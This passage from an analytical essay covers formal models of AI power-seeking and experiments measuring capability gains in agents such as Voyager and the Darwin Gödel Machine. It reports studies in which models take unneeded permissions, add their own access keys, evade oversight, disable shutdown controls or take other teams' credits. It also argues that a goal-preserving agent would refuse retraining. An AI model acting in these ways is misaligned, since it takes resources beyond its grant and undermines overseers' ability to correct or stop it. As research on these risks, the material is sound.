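- Go-Explore, which its developers designed for games with rare rewards, is probably good enough to discover most of the options in the level. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

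In the second case, an agent that reliably got the highest score would leave under any positive rewards, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone. The swap is needed only for a learner that sometimes collects only one item.

In this example, the gain in exploration determines whether the theorem applies, whereas with a key or a workshop, the modeller describes the gain and asks whether most reward functions favour acquiring it. The same thing happens in the appendix example. With pol₂, swapping the reward of s5 with that of s1 or s2 makes an agent that would have gone right go left, so in every orbit at least twice as many reward functions send the agent left as right. With pol₃, the larger set is on the right, so the majority send it right instead. A modeller who applies the result for pol₃ to an agent with pol₂ will therefore predict the wrong move.

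Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because users want systems that they can direct at many tasks. They argued in 2022 that the agents of the time posed no danger of resisting shutdown because those agents couldn't learn the necessary series of actions, not because their goals gave them no reason to resist. They don't see how to apply their theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes, and they don't prove that any particular real training process is retargetable at scale.

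Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents, which reassigns only the rewards that training left open, concerns the goal that the agent has learned, whereas pol concerns the agent's skill in pursuing a goal. The result still suggests that broader experience can weaken the case for acquiring a tool. In the earlier example of a trained robot, crafting was better with probability 0.49 when three outcomes were unknown, but only 0.2 when the robot had already found two of them disappointing and one remained unknown.

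### How much a competent agent must know

So far the modeller has stipulated pol. Recent theorems constrain it by showing that an agent can't be good at a wide range of goals without knowing a good deal about its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal as an instruction and acts on it. A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach the landing, then open the door, then enter the lab", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest series. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

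They prove that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens nine times out of ten and a robot has to try it ten times. The robot meets its goal if it first goes left and then opens the door at most k times, or if it first goes right and then opens the door more than k times. For k = 8, going left has a 0.26 chance of meeting the goal and going right has a 0.74 chance, so a perfect agent goes right. For k = 9, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it goes left. We can infer from this switch, without asking the robot for a probability, that it expects about nine successes in ten.

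With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.063 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 and 0.02 for one that can handle depth 501. At P = 0.01 and depth 51, the maximum error is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent might not know that a rare event can happen. An agent that only aims at the next state needs no model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for such goals put no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

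Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. For random choices, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two sides of every bet would always have a 1/2 chance of winning, which is at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices would give no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. For the same door and the same 10 per cent failure rate, the maximum error is 0.14 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at choices between two series of steps, rather than at every goal up to a given depth.

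Harwood and colleagues ask how much an agent must know to pursue a single goal perfectly. They start from complete ignorance, with all possible transition probabilities equally likely. For any goal that doesn't give every state the same reward, each of the mⁿ deterministic policies (for n states and m actions) is the only optimal one in an equal share of possible worlds. This is because a world where one policy is best can be turned into a world where another is best by swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ, and this swap pairs the two sets of worlds one to one. With five states and two actions, learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to 1/32 of what they were, which is 5 bits of information. In general it takes n log₂ m bits, or 200 bits for 100 states and four actions.

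This gives a rough scale for the distance between pol₁ and pol₃. A policy chosen at random carries no information about the world. An agent that reliably ends up with the optimal policy in any world it is placed in must have obtained n log₂ m bits from its own experience or from its designers. Harwood and colleagues don't say how much information an almost optimal agent needs, or how an agent stores it.

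A modeller could use the measures δ and n from Richens and colleagues in place of a capability variable. They describe how good the agent is without describing its code, and their theorem links any improvement to a more accurate model of the world. But these results don't combine easily with those about power. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes terminal states, doors that lock for good and the fork at the workbench. Under this assumption, an agent can always return to the best long-run pattern, so at γ = 1 every state has the same POWER and a perfectly farsighted agent can't gain power by moving.

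### When an upgrade changes the goal

All these models keep the agent's goal fixed while its abilities change. POWER uses the same reward function throughout a trajectory, and pol takes a reward function as given. Tarsney assumes his agents are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will go on maximising expected utility. An agent that rewrites its own code or is trained further can't assume this.

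Suppose the cart from the steering example wants to reach the lab and is indifferent between the store and the yard. With its original gear, it reaches the lab with probability 0.6. Retraining would raise its accuracy to 0.9, with a 0.05 chance of ending up in each of the other two places, but with probability q it would also make the cart want to reach the store instead. Judged by the cart's present goal, retraining is worth 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q, which is more than 0.6 only if q is below about 35 per cent. POWER with uniform rewards rises from 0.60 to 0.71 whatever q is, because the calculation assumes that the retrained cart still pursues its original reward function.

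A modeller can add the goal to the state, but then has to decide which goal to judge outcomes by. If it is the original goal, the cart's behaviour after its goal changes is no longer a choice made to serve the original. That behaviour therefore belongs in the transition table as a fixed response, like the guard locking the lab. Bostrom listed preserving one's final goals and cognitive enhancement as separate aims, and in this example the two can conflict. With q at 50 per cent, a cart whose goal is to reach the lab should refuse the better steering.

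## Measuring a capability gain in a working agent

The modeller could calculate the effect of retraining the cart because the example gave every probability. Working agents, such as language models that play games or write software, come without a transition table, and nobody can write down the policy generator (pol) that turns their goals into behaviour. An experimenter can still estimate what a gain adds by running the agent with and without it. Calculations below without a named author are new.

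### A test with a fixed budget

The experimenter fixes an environment, a list of goals, and a budget of steps, time or compute for each attempt. She then changes one thing, such as a tool, a stored skill or the hardware, and records which goals the agent reaches within the budget and how often. If every goal counts equally, the average success rate is a rough estimate of POWER_pol for that list. She should also keep the rate for each goal, because the average doesn't show whether a tool helps with one goal but hinders another.

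A test can detect the gain from a key under any budget that leaves time to use it, because the agent never opens the door without the key. The test may miss the gain from a learned skill if the budget is too large. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 5 per cent of its attempts before practice and on 50 per cent afterwards. If the budget allows three attempts, the robot gets in 14 per cent of the time before practice and 88 per cent afterwards. If it allows a hundred, the figures are 99.4 per cent and almost 100 per cent, so the test misses the skill. The test also needs to record how often the robot gets in, because k-step reach would count the door as open to the unpractised robot after a single attempt.

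The experimenter also has to decide whether the time spent acquiring the gain counts towards the budget. If it doesn't, the test compares having the gain with lacking it. If it does, the test measures whether the gain makes up for the time spent acquiring it within the budget.

### Pickaxes and routines in Minecraft

Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, contains two different kinds of gain. A player needs at least a wooden pickaxe to get cobblestone from stone. The player can then use the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe, and later tools make it possible to mine iron and diamond. Like the robot's key, a pickaxe changes the dynamics, and the inventory is the capability variable. A stored routine for making a shovel is like the robot's door-opening routine and can only improve pol.

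Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such routines in Voyager, an agent that used the language model GPT-4 to propose tasks and write a short program for each one. Voyager stored a program in a library if a second copy of GPT-4 judged that it had worked, and retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. Wang and colleagues never retrained GPT-4. They ran Voyager three times with the library and three times without it, with a limit of 160 prompting iterations (rounds of asking GPT-4 for code). The table gives the average number of iterations Voyager took to get its first tool of each kind.

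| Tool | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 7 (3 of 3 runs) | 6 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Stone | 9 (3 of 3 runs) | 11 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Iron | 29 (3 of 3 runs) | 21 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Diamond | Never (0 of 3 runs) | 102 (1 of 3 runs) |

The last row is weak evidence of a new ability. If the library had no effect and one of the six runs succeeded by luck, there would still be a 50% chance that the successful run was one with the library.

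In a second test, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. This took away every pickaxe, so the agent kept only its library. With a budget of 50 iterations, the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it. The average number of iterations differed much more, ranging across tasks from 26 to 36 without the library and from 18 to 21 with it. A budget of 25 iterations lies between the two averages for every task, so success rates would probably have differed widely under that budget, though they were almost the same with 50.

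The budget's unit also matters. Faster hardware makes no difference to a budget of 160 iterations. But if each iteration took a minute and the budget were one hour, the run that made a diamond tool after 102 iterations would have ended before making it. Hardware twice as fast would have allowed 120 iterations, enough to make the tool.

Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all 12 attempts at the unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it completed four. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) accordingly classes the library as a tool that the unchanging language model curates. A modeller could therefore treat the library as part of the environment, but it would differ from a pickaxe because its programs use only commands the agent already had.

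Comparisons between whole agents are harder to interpret because the agents can differ in several components. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 iterations, 3.3 times as many as its rivals, but one of those rivals, AutoGPT, lacked the proposed tasks and the checking step as well as the library. The number of items Voyager found fell by 93 per cent when Wang and colleagues replaced the proposed tasks with random ones, and by 73 per cent when they removed the checking step.

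### Agents after Voyager

Even with a better language model, Voyager did not make diamond tools reliably. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) reran it with the newer GPT-5-mini, and it made a diamond tool in two of six runs. Their own agent made one in all six, after 35 iterations on average. Their agent's stored skills call one another, and when a task fails, the agent traces the fault to a particular skill and repairs it.

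Without the repair step, the agent failed to make a diamond tool in all three runs. If repair had no effect, the chance that the only three failures in nine runs would all fall in that group is 1 in 84, so this is much stronger evidence than the single diamond run of 2023. The new agent also outperformed Voyager with a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, succeeding in all six runs while Voyager succeeded in one of six. In one run with GPT-5-mini, the agent went on to obtain obsidian, which requires a diamond pickaxe. In that run, a better policy led the agent to a tool that changed the dynamics.

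Stored skills can also make up for a weaker model. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) compares the same models with and without a skill system on a set of Minecraft tasks. With skills, the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B rises from 57.7 to 73.0 per cent and that of Kimi K3 from 69.8 to 79.4 per cent, so Qwen3.8-27B with skills does better than Kimi K3 without them. In robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that earlier experience raised one agent's success on matched simulated scenes from 8.5 to 30.2 per cent. However, *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, on which the effect of added skills varied widely and depended on their quality.

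All these gains are improvements in pol, but an agent can store them either in a skill library, where it could lose them, or in the trained model itself. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates gains in the library from gains in the model by testing trained agents with and without their libraries on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

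| Training | Success with library | Success without library |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, no library | – | 58.6% |
| Library that discards poor skills | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Library that keeps every skill | 71.9% | 53.1% |

In the second row, the agent keeps 14.1 of the 19.5 points it gained over standard training when the experimenter removes its skill library. In the third row, the agent does worse without its library than an agent that never had one. An experimenter who tested that agent only with its library would record a gain of 13.3 points and miss its dependence on the library.

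### An agent that rewrites its own code

Voyager's routines acted on a game. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose agents write software and apply the same ability to their own code. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model that stays fixed and a program that lets the model run shell commands and edit files. Each of the 80 rounds then has four steps:

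1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

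| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, agents get better at the benchmark but never use their improved ability to make the next agent. This version still gains 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that improved agents are also better at making the next agent, but Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so nobody knows how much of the difference is due to chance.

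The last two rows show the value of the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so an agent's score is an imperfect guide to what its descendants can do. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine accounts for this by guiding its search with a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further development, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

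The discovered improvements include an editing tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and uses a language model to pick the best attempt. The starting agent could run any shell command, so it could already have made the same edits. The gain is therefore mainly an improvement in policy.

A modeller who counts only the fixed language model as the agent can also describe the gain as changed dynamics, because the model's editing command now does something different. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly treats calls to the language model as a fixed resource, and the agents' code and the archive as changeable state. The code then serves as the capability variable. Both encodings fit, but neither adds reachable states.

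### What the rise in scores includes

The comparison doesn't fix the amount of compute per task, and an agent can raise its score just by using more compute to make several attempts. If attempts were independent and the agent always recognised a correct one, three attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would solve 49 per cent of tasks. The actual effect is smaller because when one attempt at a hard problem fails, the others tend to fail too. Only a test with a fixed number of model calls could separate the effect of extra attempts from that of better methods.

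Selection also inflates the scores, because the winner is the best of many agents on the tasks used to choose it. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes many tasks not used to choose the winner, Zhang and colleagues found a rise from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24.

Some of the gain carries over to new conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed there. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its modified code scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting code. The Polyglot agent transferred less well. Its changes to the code raised the score by 16.5 points with o3-mini, but by only about one point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence of general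 improvement, but the small gains with Claude suggest that many of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, Epoch AI (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

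Faulty tests lower the scores of both the starting and final agents, so they don't explain the rise. Memorised solutions are a greater concern, because a better workflow could help a model retrieve them without making it better at new problems. Zhang and colleagues added Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, so the 16.5-point rise there is the safer estimate of the gain.

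### Whether agents choose the gain

These systems became more capable because people built or instructed them to. Wang and colleagues instructed Voyager to discover as many different things as possible and to write reusable programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent receives its proposed feature as a task to carry out, and each agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) receives an instruction to make one specified change to itself. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) builds its own tools while it fixes software, but only after its prompt suggests doing so, and it gets a reminder after every step. The developers found that the agent needed these reminders to make useful tools. A measured gain therefore shows what an agent can do with a capability, but not whether it would have sought one without being told to.

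Stroganov (2026) comes closer to testing the choice in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. He gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In 18 of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal and its instructions allowed it to stop at once. The models still wrote 134 new prompts in these runs, about seven per run.

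When a run ended depended mostly on the model. Across all conditions, two Claude models always declared that they had finished, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. The set-up gave the models little to do except rewrite themselves, and rewriting took no time away from any other task. A new prompt also doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. The experiment shows that some models will keep modifying themselves when they are able to, but not that they seek capability as a means to other goals.

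Two other experiments gave agents ordinary work and watched for unrequested capability gains. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and set 2,800 tasks. An agent counted as power-seeking if it took resources or permissions that the task didn't need, evaded oversight or resisted termination. For example, it might configure remote access as requested and then add a key of its own. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5 per cent for each model. When they prompted models to seek power, the judge detected the power-seeking every time, so the low rates don't seem to come from an insensitive test. However, the agents could complete their tasks without the extra powers, so they had little to gain by taking them.

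In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and varied how much there was to gain. The shortcuts included running a job on graphics processors through another account with a higher quota, taking computing credits from a different team, and disabling shutdown controls. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

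| Condition | Samples with shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows give the most direct evidence about motive, because they differ only in whether the shortcut was useful. Agents took it more often when it helped, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Even then the rate was only 8 per cent, perhaps because the official procedure worked just as well. The theorems predict nothing for an agent that does equally well either way. The results provide little evidence about computing power in particular, because the task with the processor quota and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

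None of these three experiments both penalises an agent for acquiring a permitted capability and varies how many outcomes the capability opens. The delay formula already predicts the results of such a test. The experimenter would give each room a random score between 0 and 1, show the agent all the scores, and deduct 10 per cent from its result if it stopped to craft a tool first. An agent that maximises its score would craft in 65 per cent of trials if two rooms were open from the start and the tool opened eight more, but in only 17 per cent if ten were open and the tool opened ten more. An agent that improves itself only when told to would craft less often than predicted in the first case, and one that collects tools for their own sake would craft more often than predicted in the second.
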